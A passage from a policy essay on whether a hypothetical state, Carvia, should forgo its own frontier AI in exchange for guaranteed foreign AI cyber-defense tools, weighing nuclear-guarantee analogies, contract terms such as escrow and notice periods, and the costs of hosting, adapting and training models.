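Ukrainians now view the bargain very differently. *Assurances Are Not Guarantees* reports that about 30% wanted to keep nuclear weapons in 1994, while in December 2024, 73% supported restoring them. Ukraine has signed 28 bilateral security agreements under a framework the G7 launched in 2023, but its officials call them supplements, not substitutes.

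The wording of a promise would matter as much for Carvia as it did for Ukraine. A provider that promises to "support Carvia's cyber resilience" could stop the service and still claim to have kept its word. A promise to supply each new model within 60 days of its release leaves much less room for argument.

### How AI supply differs from a nuclear guarantee

A nuclear guarantee works by threat, so if it succeeds, the protector never has to use its weapons and the protected state needs nothing from the protector day to day. But AI tools protect a state only while someone is using them, or through fixes already made with them.

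A supply promise is easier to test than a nuclear guarantee. West Germans could never find out whether the United States would fight a nuclear war for them, but Carvia would know within hours if its service stopped. The protector also risks less, because supplying Carvia takes computing time and carries some risk of misuse, while defending Paris could have led to the destruction of New York. Carvia could reasonably trust its service to continue in an ordinary week more than de Gaulle trusted the American guarantee.

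An unreliable guarantee can still deter an attack. A Soviet leader who saw a 20% chance of American nuclear retaliation might well have decided against attacking. But a hosted scanner with a 20% chance of being available in a crisis gives Carvia only about a fifth of the protection it would otherwise provide.

A provider can also weaken the AI defenses it supplies without openly breaking its promise. It can delay an update, tighten a filter or move Carvia to a slower service. These small failures add up because AI tools become outdated quickly, unlike a well-maintained nuclear warhead from 1990, which can still destroy a city.

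The nuclear record is therefore more useful for predicting how states will respond to a promise than for judging how well AI tools will protect them. The comparison is also limited because a state can resume nuclear work after a long break, whereas an AI team that stops work soon falls far behind.

### Terms that would make the promise firmer

In the worked example, the provider has a net gain of 3 if it breaks its promise after Carvia closes its program. Carvia therefore needs terms that increase the provider's loss from breaking the promise, reduce its gain, or both, by more than 3 in total. In a crisis the gain could be well above 9, so Carvia should rely most on terms that work without the provider's cooperation.

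**Published criteria** for who gets access and what can end it would make it harder for the provider to disguise a political decision as a technical one. They would also give the provider's own officials a rule to point to. The German Marshall Fund suggests a transatlantic working group on frontier AI and a coalition of allies to agree on common access standards. Such rules would probably help prevent careless or improvised decisions, but they would do less to restrain a determined government, which could cite national security and accept some criticism.

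**A notice period** would give Carvia time to finish its scans, save its results and find another supplier. The provider would also gain less from threatening to cut off the service, because a cutoff in 90 days is a weaker threat than one tonight. But the US order of June 2026 took effect the same day, and an agreement with only the company could not have stopped it. Notice is more credible if the equipment enforces it. For instance, the provider could install a sealed machine in Carvia that runs the model for 90 days without an outside connection.

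Carvia's own obligations could also end automatically. Patell and Guest cite the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran as a partial precedent. Any party to that deal could report a serious breach to the UN Security Council, and UN sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. An AI agreement could similarly release Carvia from its ban on frontier development if the service stopped for, say, 30 days. The provider could not block the release with a veto or a long dispute. But the release would help Carvia little unless it had kept the ability to restart its program.

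Having several providers reduces what can be gained by cutting Carvia off, even if Carvia rarely uses its second provider, because it can move at least some of its work. For this to work, the providers must answer to different governments. In 2026 that means using both an American and a Chinese source for the best models, and each government might object to Carvia using the other's. Open-weight models avoid some of this difficulty.

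Keeping the model's weights in Carvia would further reduce the provider's gain from breaking its promise. If that gain fell from 9 to 5, breaking the promise would no longer be worthwhile, though the provider would regain some leverage as the model became outdated.

A provider that won't hand over the weights might place them in escrow. An independent party in another country would hold an encrypted copy and release the key if the service stopped without notice. Businesses already do something similar with source code, in case a software supplier goes bankrupt. The provider would have to deposit every new model, and someone would have to distinguish a broken promise from a technical failure. The provider's government could also pressure the escrow holder, so a small friendly country might be a poor choice.

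Special chips might someday make providers more willing to share weights. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) describe AI chips with an added processor that enforces agreed rules. For example, such a chip could run a model for defensive work but prevent anyone from copying it. If two blocs distrust each other, each could supply its own version of the processor, and the device would shut down if the two disagreed. This would reassure a provider that fears theft, but it would be dangerous for Carvia because the provider could stop the chip by making its own processor disagree. Aarne and Petrie also warn that a hidden flaw in the processor could let one bloc restrict the other's chips. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that the technology could take several years to develop.

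**Chips as collateral** would give Carvia something to take if the provider broke its word. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep many AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely in normal times. If the United States broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy them. Carvia could ask the provider to build a large data center there on these terms. The collateral would have to grow with the provider's wealth, since a data center that matters today could be a minor loss in ten years. It would also work better if the provider's government shared the loss, because that government might not care much about a company's property.

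**Mutual dependence** gives the provider a reason to keep its promise, because breaking it could mean losing supplies it already needs. The German Marshall Fund notes that Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea supply crucial parts of the AI industry. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, and those machines rely on German optics. If the threat of losing such supplies raised the penalty for breaking the promise from 6 to 10, breaking it would leave the provider worse off by 1.

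Losing a hosted model hurts within a day, however, while chip factories cut off from new ASML machines could keep running for some time on the ones they already have. ASML also depends on American parts, and Washington has used that dependence to limit ASML's sales to China. A cutoff would also hurt ASML and its customers in friendly countries.

Carvia makes no lithography machines, so it would have to rely on allies to retaliate on its behalf. That creates another commitment problem, since the Netherlands might promise to support Carvia and then decide that doing so isn't worth a quarrel with Washington. The threat of retaliation would be much more believable if the Netherlands used the same service under the same agreement, because a cutoff would then hurt the Dutch as well.

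## What shared defenses do not supply, and why security services want their own

Even if the provider kept every promise and its tools worked perfectly, Carvia's government would still have to punish attackers, prove who they were, spy on its neighbor, train its own staff and bargain with the provider. Defensive tools do little of this. But a state can often do these jobs with what it already has, such as an army, allies or trade sanctions, so a gap in the tools isn't automatically a reason to build a frontier model.

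### Deterrence by threat

A state can deter an attack by making it likely to fail or by threatening to make the attacker pay for it. Shared defenses only make it likely to fail. If an attempt costs almost nothing, an attack is worth trying when

sG > arC

Here s is the chance that the attack succeeds, and G is what the attacker would gain. The chance that the victim identifies the attacker is a, the chance that the victim then retaliates is r, and C is what the attacker would lose from the retaliation.

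Suppose, with invented numbers, that G and C are both 10, half of all attacks on Carvia succeed, and Carvia identifies 60% of its attackers and retaliates against half of those. An attacker expects to gain 5 and lose 3, so it attacks. If the provider's tools cut the success rate to 25%, the expected gain falls to 2.5, which is less than the expected loss, and the attacker has no reason to attack. But if Carvia could never retaliate, the expected loss would be zero, and even an attack with a 5% chance of success would be worth trying repeatedly.

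A threat to a state doesn't have to involve AI. In *ASPI Defence Conference, Q&A* (2026), Australia's defense minister, Richard Marles, talked about deterrence mainly in terms of submarines and other conventional forces. He expects AI to be used in all of them, from fighter jets to an infantry soldier's equipment, but he did not suggest that it could replace them.

A threat to answer a cyberattack with conventional force is harder to believe when the attack is small. In July 2022, hackers working for Iran shut down Albanian government websites and online services. Albania broke off diplomatic relations with Iran that September, and the US imposed sanctions on Iran's intelligence ministry. Within days, another attack hit the computer system at Albania's borders. Carvia's army may well deter an attack on the power grid, but it probably wouldn't deter the theft of tax records, because nobody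 would expect it to fire missiles in response.

Carvia could answer small attacks in kind without a frontier model, though one would help. It would choose the target, so it wouldn't have to break into its neighbor's best-defended network. An open-weight model running on its own computers and directed by skilled people would probably be enough. But the easiest targets are often hospitals and other civilian services, which a government that respects international law would have to leave alone.

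### Proof of who attacked

Shared tools can take malware apart and compare it with earlier samples, which can help identify the attacker, but attackers can plant false clues. The malware that disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea contained code meant to make it look North Korean, and the US later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack.

The best evidence often comes from spying. From 2014 the Dutch intelligence service AIVD watched a Russian hacking group from inside the group's network, and reportedly used a security camera to see the hackers arrive for work. It warned the Americans about attacks on their government. The Netherlands, a small country, did this years before frontier AI existed.

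A state without such sources can rely on someone else's attribution. Albania could name Iran as the attacker because Microsoft and the FBI had investigated. But a provider might not want to name a state it is friendly with, or might name a culprit without giving Carvia evidence it could share. Carvia can reduce this risk cheaply by keeping complete records of activity on its own networks and asking two allies to examine them separately. A better model would speed up the analysis but couldn't make up for missing records.

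### Secret operations

An intelligence service that wants to break into a foreign network can't sensibly use a hosted AI service to do it, because the provider could watch the operation or refuse to help.

Even close allies may get narrower use of the same model. The Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's electronic spy agency, has shared intelligence with the NSA for decades. The Strategist's *As Trump restricts frontier AI, Australia needs options* reports that the directorate negotiated access to Mythos to check for vulnerabilities, not for offensive operations like those the NSA reportedly runs with the model.

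Allies can sometimes make an operation unnecessary by sharing what their own spies find, but only about targets that interest them. Carvia's service therefore has a better case for having its own AI for these operations than for anything else on the list. It first needs a model it can run in secret and retrain for its own work, which an open-weight model allows. Such a model would lag behind the most advanced ones, but this would matter mainly against the neighbor's most carefully protected systems.

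Carvia should therefore check whether the offer would bar it only from training frontier models or also from retraining open ones. Its spies would keep most of what they need only if they could still retrain open models, and one badly drafted definition could rule that out.

### Trained people

A provider can send tools faster than Carvia can train people to use them. A tool may also worsen the shortage of trained analysts, because it would handle the routine cases that junior analysts usually learn on. Carvia could have its staff work through some incidents by hand and run regular exercises with the service switched off.

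None of this requires a national frontier model. Britain built one of the world's best testing teams without training a frontier model in government. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a minister telling the House of Lords that Britain's AI Security Institute was one of a handful of organizations to get both Mythos and Fable before release. People who have trained a large model understand some things that testers may miss, such as how a flaw in the data becomes a flaw in the model, but a state can teach much of that with a small model.

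### Weight in negotiations with the provider

A state that could build a rival model would probably get better terms from its provider, much as Britain regained American nuclear cooperation after testing a hydrogen bomb. Few states can build one, so most have to find something the provider wants.

In *AI in Australia's interests* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese argued that AI companies need land and energy, which Australia has, so it can set terms, but only before the companies build. The economist Raymond Vernon argued almost the reverse about mines and oil fields in 1971. He thought that a host country's bargaining position improves once a foreign company has invested in something it can't move. For access to models, Albanese is probably closer to the truth, because a company can keep its data center running in Australia and still switch off a service to the Australian government,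 so the government should demand guaranteed access before it grants the building permit.

A report covered by IT Brief Australia finds that Australia has little competitive advantage in building frontier models and suggests using critical minerals as leverage to secure advanced chips.

Sevenard and Cook (2026), in *Mythos and the Coming End of European Digital Sovereignty*, are more pessimistic about Europe, arguing that it will be unable to retaliate if Washington restricts access because retaliation would hurt Europe more. Their argument, which draws partly on the fictional scenario *Europe 2031*, fits the future they fear better than the present, in which chipmakers everywhere still need Dutch machines. But they are right that a threat gives a state little leverage if carrying it out would close that state's own factories.

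Skill at testing may help a state get access, but does not entitle the state to it. According to IPPR's *Locked in*, the US has asked AI companies to hold back new models from the British institute.

### Sagan's three explanations

Security services have good reasons to want some AI of their own, but they aren't the only ones asking for it. In his 1996 article *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?*, the political scientist Scott Sagan sorted a similar mix of motives into three explanations.

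Security is the most familiar reason for a state to build nuclear weapons. The state faces a threat, usually a rival's bomb, that it can't meet in any other way. Pakistan's nuclear program, which followed India's, is the usual example.

**Domestic interests** can drive a weapons program even when the threat is weak, because scientists want the work, officers want the weapon, and politicians want votes. India first tested a nuclear device in 1974, ten years after China did. Sagan doubted that fear of China explained the timing. He pointed instead to scientists who had pressed for a test and to Prime Minister Indira Gandhi, who was unpopular before it and gained support afterward.

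**Prestige and norms** concern what a state thinks a modern country or a great power should have. Sagan thought they explained the French bomb better than the Soviet threat did, because France's neighbors faced the same threat and did not build one. He also thought norms helped persuade Ukraine to give up its warheads.

The explanations predict different reactions to a good offer of shared defenses. A government that mainly fears attack should want its own model less once it has reliable foreign tools. No foreign tool, however good, will satisfy a ministry that wants a budget. A government that wants to stand among the leading powers may find it humiliating to receive patches from one of them.

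Officials have given reasons of all three kinds since June. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, called AI capability "the central question for our national security and defense" and mentioned drones, counter-drone systems and cybersecurity (Nolan, 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*). The argument is stronger for cybersecurity than for drones, because drones often have to run small models on onboard chips. In France, former prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls infrastructure can unplug it.

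Domestic interests are just as easy to find. When Andy Burnham became Britain's prime minister in July, he promised to use public procurement to back British industry, according to Computer Weekly's *Kanishka Narayan takes on AI sovereignty in Burnham cabinet* (2026). Charlton, an Australian assistant minister, said in his *Speech to AFR AI Summit* that Australia could either build an AI industry or rent one, and that the choice would shape its prosperity and security.

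Albanese's speech contains all three. He warned that a country that always depends on someone else will always be vulnerable, promised good jobs, and placed AI alongside national achievements such as public health insurance and the secret ballot.

So the speeches can't show which motive matters most. Sagan similarly complained that once a state has built nuclear weapons, a historian can nearly always find a threat that seems to explain why.

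### Who gains from talk of sovereignty

A skeptic would say that people mostly use the word "sovereignty" to make subsidies sound respectable. In October 2026 the British trade body UKAI called for AI sovereignty plans in the autumn budget and warned that Britain could become a "vassal state" (Woollacott, 2026, *'Britain risks becoming a vassal state' without bold AI sovereignty plans*). Nine days earlier, *AI minister warned UK risks becoming 'high-value AI customer'* (Koopman, 2026) had reported a similar warning, with urgent investment in domestic firms as the proposed remedy.

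Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, told Nolan that talk of a race helps the people who develop the technology. If foreign models are only a few percentage points better, she doubts that closing the gap is worth the cost, and she prefers smaller models and alliances. Her advice is sensible for many public services but weaker for cyber defense against a state with frontier AI, where small differences matter more.

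Matthias Bauer, who directs a trade policy institute in Brussels, is "highly sceptical" that the Trump administration would use a kill switch on digital services in Europe or Britain. A House of Lords Library paper quoted him in July, a month after the US had cut foreigners off from two AI models. His doubt is still reasonable for email and cloud storage, where a general shutdown would cost American companies far more than cutting off two models.

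The skeptics explain the lobbying well, but they don't show that the lobbyists are wrong about the danger. A company can profit from fear of a real danger, as sellers of fire extinguishers do. It is more useful to ask what governments buy in response to that fear.

| What to look at | Suggests a security motive | Suggests an industrial motive |
|---|---|---|
| Where the money goes | Testing, staff, spare computing power and a model that works after a cutoff | A flagship model or shares in domestic companies |
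| Who may supply it | Any trustworthy supplier outside the provider's control | Domestic companies only |
| How the government measures success | Exercises with the foreign service switched off | Jobs, investment and rankings |
| Who gets it first | Agencies with secret data or urgent defensive work | Whichever customers help the company grow |

No single sign is conclusive, since a subsidized company can still produce a good fallback.

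### What governments have bought and planned

The EU's plans of July 7 come closest to showing a security motive. In its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the European Commission promised rules on who should get access to advanced cyber models, including contingency measures in case a company or a foreign government withdraws them. It also planned a secure platform for testing models on realistic copies of critical networks, a separate European body to evaluate models, and training for security staff. The evaluation body was due in 2027 and the rest by the end of 2026.

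None of the plan's nine key actions is to train a frontier model. One would let member states test, adapt and run existing models on European computers. Another is a competition to build AI that helps repair flaws, the step where Project Glasswing got stuck.

Elsewhere in the plan, the Commission argues that Europe must develop its own frontier AI, at a cost of hundreds of billions of euros that public money could only partly cover. It has already given computing time to a consortium building an open model in all 24 official EU languages. Covering every language could be valuable to a Maltese school, but it has little to do with finding flaws in code. Prestige and a fair division of benefits among member states better explain the choice of languages.

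The Commission's proposed cloud rules are harder to interpret. According to Nolan, a strong European sovereignty standard would cover only about 10% of public cloud contracts, which could mean the Commission wanted to protect the most sensitive uses and leave the rest open. Cristina Caffarra, who heads an industry initiative for European technology, instead called the wider package "very feeble" and blamed American pressure.

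Britain's spending looks more like industrial policy. The minister who praised the AI Security Institute in the Lords also cited £1.6 billion for sovereign AI, with £500 million for British AI firms and £1.1 billion for a hardware plan. The UK government's *A decisive shift to power British AI* had announced that plan on June 8, before the cutoff. The plan includes a £750 million supercomputer and a promise to buy £150 million of new, untried kinds of chips from startups and British designers. The chip purchase is an investment in industry, but the supercomputer could become a real fallback if the government reserved time on it for running open-weight models in an emergency.

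The UK government's *Sovereign AI invests in UK startup reinventing AI chips* (2026), published in August, describes its fund's startups as a source of well-paid jobs across the country. In July, a parliamentary committee had complained that Britain lacked a framework for technology partnerships and that even allies could cut off its access to technology, according to MLex's *AI sector in UK needs sovereign strategy to avoid tech cutoff* (2026). Narayan's definition of sovereignty, as summarized in the University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI*, is modest in that a country needs enough leverage to make its own choices but doesn't have to own every layer of the technology. By that standard, Britain's testing institute may contribute more to its sovereignty than several of its startups do.

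Australia has chosen to stay close to the US. Marles agreed that the June restrictions were "teething problems" and said they did not worry him about the alliance, but also called them a reminder that Australia must gain some "agency" in AI. He later presented collaboration as the way to gain it, according to Defence Connect's *Australia to step up artificial intelligence integration across military, energy*. In July Albanese set up an Office of AI and promised binding national standards for large data centers. He also wants American and other frontier companies to invest in Australia. Their investment would bring jobs and some bargaining power, but it would not protect Australia from another American order.

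South Korea's program began before the cutoff. In August 2025 its science ministry chose five teams to build national models and planned to eliminate some in stages. In January 2026 it dropped Naver, an internet company whose model used a component from China's Alibaba. A strict rule against foreign parts could reflect fear of hidden weaknesses, which are hard to detect, or a wish for a fully Korean model. Japan's test of GLM-5.3 was a much cheaper step.

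### What the security services chose

France's domestic intelligence service, the DGSI, announced in June that it would replace software from the US company Palantir with a system from the French company ChapsVision. The software combines and searches large amounts of an agency's own data. France bought Palantir's product after the terrorist attacks of 2015, becoming the first country outside the US to do so, according to Defense Brief's *Shifting the Narrative*.

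Accounts differ on whether Germany's domestic intelligence service, the BfV, has also changed vendors. The German Marshall Fund writes that it has. Defense Brief describes only a signal that the BfV would choose ChapsVision over Palantir, a choice that would not necessarily replace an existing supplier.

According to Defense Brief, this is about more than protecting a national champion, because Germany would be buying from a French company. That is fair, though European industry still benefits. The June shutdown probably didn't cause either decision, since an intelligence service would be unlikely to choose such a system within days.

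Both services seem to have cared most about who controls the system that holds their secrets, and neither bought a frontier model. To get that control, the DGSI accepted a much smaller supplier, ChapsVision, which has revenue of about €300 million, compared with about $5 billion for Palantir.

The US government wants the same control over its own suppliers. On June 5, a week before the cutoff, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He told national security agencies to make sure, through contracts or other means, that no company or adversary could disable, degrade or secretly alter an AI system they depend on. They are to buy from several suppliers and quickly adopt the best models. Where commercial products don't meet their security needs, they may customize AI or develop it themselves.

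Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate these policies, but they can grant exceptions for up to a year. Other orders call for common testing methods, secure computing facilities, staff training and a reserve of outside AI experts.

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, a former senior intelligence analyst describes the memorandum as a way to manage dependence on technology the government did not design and cannot replicate. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over military uses probably also influenced the memorandum. The companies Trump wanted to restrain are American, so a wish to protect domestic companies from foreign rivals can't explain it.

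The United States has the world's best AI models, but its government still worries that someone else could switch them off. It therefore demanded control over how agencies run AI, without ordering them to train their own frontier model. Carvia could copy the US measures for a second supplier, testing, staff training and a reserve of experts. Copying the contract terms would help it much less, because its provider would have to obey another government first.

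## What a state's own capability costs at each level

A dependent state that wants the control over AI that the US memorandum demands has to know what each level costs. Woodward and Rogoyski, researchers at the University of Surrey, have estimated the cost of most levels. They argue that access to frontier AI is becoming part of national cyber defense, and that the June order proved a foreign government can take that access away. Almost no state can avoid this risk by training its own frontier models, because that costs billions of dollars and the cost rises every year. But a state can run and test models built by others for tens or hundreds of millions of dollars.

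The table uses their ranges for testing, hosting and adapting, which they give only as orders of magnitude. The two training figures are estimates based on the evidence below.

| Level | Rough cost | What it guards against | What usually stays foreign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using | Staff pay, plus model fees | Flaws in national code that nobody abroad looks for | The model and its computers |
| Testing | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Tools that miss threats or refuse work in a crisis | The model |
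| Hosting | Tens to low hundreds of millions | Withdrawal, rationing, a provider that watches | The chips and the original model |
| Adapting | Under $10 million per model | Threats the provider left out | The chips and the starting model |
| Training below the frontier | Tens of millions per model | Having no foreign model to start from | The chips |
| Training at the frontier | Billions a year | A long lag, weak bargaining power | The chips |

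### Using and testing

Model fees are falling fast. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, found that the cost of a given level of AI performance has dropped about 13-fold a year since 2023, on five benchmarks in math, science and games of skill. If code analysis followed the same trend, a scan that costs Carvia $1,000 today would cost about $77 a year from now. But Carvia would get that saving only if it accepted today's quality, and the cost of employing people to act on the results would not fall.

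Testing also depends mostly on people. Britain's AI Security Institute has had a budget of about £66 million (nearly $90 million) a year, near the top of Woodward and Rogoyski's range. A single test run is cheap, so most of the money probably goes on staff who can design good tests and on the many runs needed to trust a result. Carvia could spend much less by only testing each new version of its hosted service on past incidents.

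### Hosting and adapting

Kimi K3 is one of the strongest open-weight models. Its developer recommends running it on at least 64 accelerators, the specialized chips that AI models use. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a cluster of 100,000 such chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion, or $30,000 to $50,000 per chip. At that price, the hardware for one copy of Kimi K3 would cost about $2 million to $3 million.

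Small public projects can pay far more. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of government-backed AI projects from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, lists a French supercomputer extension with 112 AMD chips and a budget of about $26 million. At that rate, 64 chips would cost about $15 million. Carvia would also want several copies so that many analysts could work at once, a second site in case someone attacked the first, and engineers on call. The total would still fall within Woodward and Rogoyski's range for hosting.

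Smaller models need much less hardware. The Atlantic Council describes new laptops that can run a model of roughly 120 billion parameters, less than a twentieth of Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion. A town hall could use such a laptop to sort through its logs while its internet connection is down.

Once a state hosts a model, adapting it is the cheapest upgrade. In June the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model it had built on Alibaba's Qwen, according to Lawfare. If a city can do this, a national cyber agency should be able to retrain an open model on its own population register. This takes clean data and a few people who know both the register and the model, which Carvia may find harder to get than the money.

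### Training

The best-known estimate of training costs comes from a 2024 study by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. It forecast that the largest training runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. Hardware made up 47% to 67% of development cost, and research staff 29% to 49%. Woodward and Rogoyski rely on this forecast, and so far it looks about right. Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, charts the costliest runs in Epoch AI's database up to July 2026 and finds that they cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4 in 2023.

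But a training run is only part of what a program costs. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that about a tenth of it went on the final training runs of models it released. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and other research. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion training its models in 2025, according to figures that Epoch AI took from news reports. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You estimates that the company's spending on computing and infrastructure was nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Much of that pays for serving customers, which a national program would do less of.

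Woodward and Rogoyski call the training run "only the visible tip", and these newer figures support them. A government that budgeted $1 billion for a frontier model based on the forecast would run out of money early.

Following the frontier is much cheaper than leading it. According to Epoch AI, a competitor who learns what worked at the frontier could repeat it for a fraction of the original cost. Better algorithms also reduce the cost, and Woodward and Rogoyski use an estimate that they halve the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes $1 billion of computing to train today would take about $125 million in two years. But if cyber capability keeps doubling every five months, frontier models will be about 28 times as capable by then.

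South Korea shows what a state can build well below the frontier. According to the CNAS index, a consortium led by the phone company SK Telecom trained a model called A.X K1 from scratch on 1,024 to 1,536 Nvidia chips in about 73 days. At an assumed rental price of $2.50 per chip per hour, that run would have cost $4.5 million to $6.7 million. If the final run was a tenth of the total computing cost, as at OpenAI, all the computing would have cost $45 million to $67 million. Woodward and Rogoyski are therefore right to distinguish training at the frontier from training in general. Many states could afford to train a model below the frontier, but it is hard to see why they would want to do so for cyber defense while they can download a better one.

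### What 184 national projects have bought

Governments have committed large sums to their own AI. CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) counts 184 projects in 67 countries by mid-2026, up from one in January 2023. Most of the projects are small or isolated, and 40% of the countries have only one. The United Arab Emirates and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of the disclosed funding, though the totals mix announced plans with actual spending.

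About 59% of the projects build infrastructure such as data centers, 32% build or adapt models, and 9% collect data. Around 40% of the model projects train from scratch, partly because governments worry about losing access to foreign models. CNAS judges that all of these models lag far behind the frontier, but they can still be useful. Switzerland trained the Apertus model, and the canton of Ticino adapted it to translate confidential documents. The adapted model does this better than Meta's Llama Scout.

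The projects still depend heavily on foreign companies, mostly American ones. More than three-fifths disclose at least one foreign partner, and four-fifths of those have an American partner. Nvidia supplies the chips for 45% of the infrastructure projects. Of the 25 model projects that name the model they started from, 14 used Meta's Llama. Dependence may be easing a little, since the share of projects with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31% to 37% between April and August. But a project that discloses no foreign partner may still run on Nvidia chips.

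CNAS correctly concludes that a national data center only moves a country's dependence from one layer of American technology to another, but the layers would fail at different speeds. If Washington cut Carvia off, a hosted model would stop at once, and so could a Carvian data center that runs on an American company's cloud software. Chips that Carvia owns would keep working until they broke or became too slow, giving it years to react. A state that can't afford to make every layer domestic should therefore start with the one that would stop first.

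Foreign staff could also leave in a crisis, and a hosted model is no use if only the provider's staff can restart it. The number of AI researchers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, according to a Stanford figure that Woodward and Rogoyski cite. That may make it easier for other countries to keep their own researchers, though they may be moving elsewhere instead.

Some states have gained better access by making promises rather than paying. The UAE accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China in return for a large AI campus with American chips. A similar promise could rule out Carvia's most useful second supplier.

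### The United Kingdom

Britain has bought some capability at nearly every level. CNAS lists Britain, India, South Korea and Taiwan among the few places with working programs in computing, models and data. The British government committed £2 billion to expand public computing capacity twentyfold by 2030. That capacity rose from about 2 to 21 exaFLOPS, a measure of calculations per second, within a year of the plan's launch in January 2025.

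The main machine is Isambard-AI in Bristol, which has about 5,400 Nvidia chips. At 64 chips per copy, it could in theory run about 85 copies of Kimi K3, though each copy might need more of these older chips. But researchers already use the machine, so Britain would have to decide in advance whose work stops when the cyber agency needs it. A group of British firms is also using Isambard-AI to build an open-weight national model, planned for late 2026.

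None of this brings Britain near the frontier. Isambard-AI draws about 5 megawatts, while a single frontier training cluster draws 130 to 180. DeepMind was founded in Britain, but the American company Alphabet owns it. When the June order came, British users lost Fable 5 along with everyone else.

Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that Britain's remaining exposure is "chiefly diplomatic rather than technical", since it has most of what money can buy except a promise of continued access. This may slightly understate the technical exposure. Having enough chips for a fallback is not the same as having a working one, and they themselves advise governments to regularly rehearse the switch to a domestic model. The University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026) summarizes their other advice: put the loss of access on the national risk register,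 negotiate guarantees between governments instead of through companies, invest in staff, and keep paying for basic security. They argue that for a country with little money, a pound spent on basic security for critical infrastructure protects more today than one spent on training an advanced model. This is very likely right, because most break-ins still use old flaws and default passwords.

Smaller states could pool their money. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power can match the United States or China alone, but that a group could keep a real choice between them. European countries already share supercomputers this way. But a shared data center would bring back the rationing problem.

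### Open-weight models as a fallback

Hosting is worth paying for only if a state has a model to host. Since providers rarely hand over their weights, this usually means an open-weight model. Chatham House considers relying on foreign open models significantly better than relying on foreign proprietary ones, but still a form of dependence. Most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese (Hedlin, 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*), and on cyber tasks they trail the best closed models by some months.

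Storing such a model is easy. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3 takes up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on a portable hard drive. But running it is expensive, so most users of very large open models reach them through a cloud company, which can stop offering them. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore tell governments to keep the weights on their own disks and own enough chips to run them.

China and the United States could both make this fallback worse. China published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies on October 16. They would cover the overseas deployment of models that contain restricted technology, but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The American order in June did nearly the opposite, cutting off a hosted service but leaving existing open models alone. A state that used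 American models online and kept Chinese ones at home as a backup could therefore lose both.

The draft would also prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for finding vulnerabilities, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). Carvia's testers need those capabilities most. The controls would not cover technology that is already public, and open-source exports would get simpler licensing, so the rules would threaten future models much more than current ones. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* describes the draft as a potential shift in Beijing's long-standing support for open-weight models.

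The idea predated October. In July China's commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss curbing foreign access to their most advanced models, and the options went as far as barring public release, according to CNAS (2026). Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, expect China to release basic models freely, review frontier ones for security, and keep the most sensitive at home. They think China is unlikely to stop open releases altogether, because open release helps make up for its shortage of computing power and gives its chipmakers a model to design for. Carvia would probably keep getting good general models, but not the ones that are best at hacking.

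The United States can make a Chinese model harder to use, though it can't recall one. In July, some American officials were reportedly considering banning US companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others replied that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, OpenAI and Anthropic were arguing the opposite in Washington that week. Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *Our position on open-weights models* that the company had never advocated a ban (Amodei, 2026).

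Such a ban would not bind Carvia directly, but American cloud companies would have to drop the models, and Washington could ask its allies to do the same. Carvia's main supply and its fallback would then both depend on one government. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) writes that developers lose control once they publish weights, and that export controls can work after that only at the right chokepoints. Chips are an obvious one, as the November license rule showed.

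A third source of strong open models would help, and Mistral comes closest to being one. Six projects in the CNAS index built on its models, but *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* found that no new project did so in 2025 after Poland's in February. Carvia's cheapest precaution is to download every strong open model on the day it appears, check it, and store it so that no government can delete it.

### Whether the money is worth it

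A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how different the levels are as insurance. Suppose that losing the hosted service during an attack would cost Carvia $10 billion. Hosting and testing cost $0.2 billion a year and would cut that loss to $4 billion. A frontier program costs $5 billion a year and would cut it to $2 billion. Each option pays for itself if

yearly risk × loss avoided > yearly cost

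Hosting and testing cost $0.2 billion a year and avoid a $6 billion loss if such a withdrawal happens, so they pay for themselves if the yearly risk is above 0.2/6, or 3.3%. The frontier program costs $5 billion a year and avoids an $8 billion loss, so it pays for itself only if the risk is above 5/8, or 62.5%. If Carvia already has hosting and testing, the frontier program costs another $4.8 billion a year and saves only another $2 billion per withdrawal. The yearly risk would have to exceed 240%, which is impossible, so protection against withdrawal can't by itself justify adding the frontier program.

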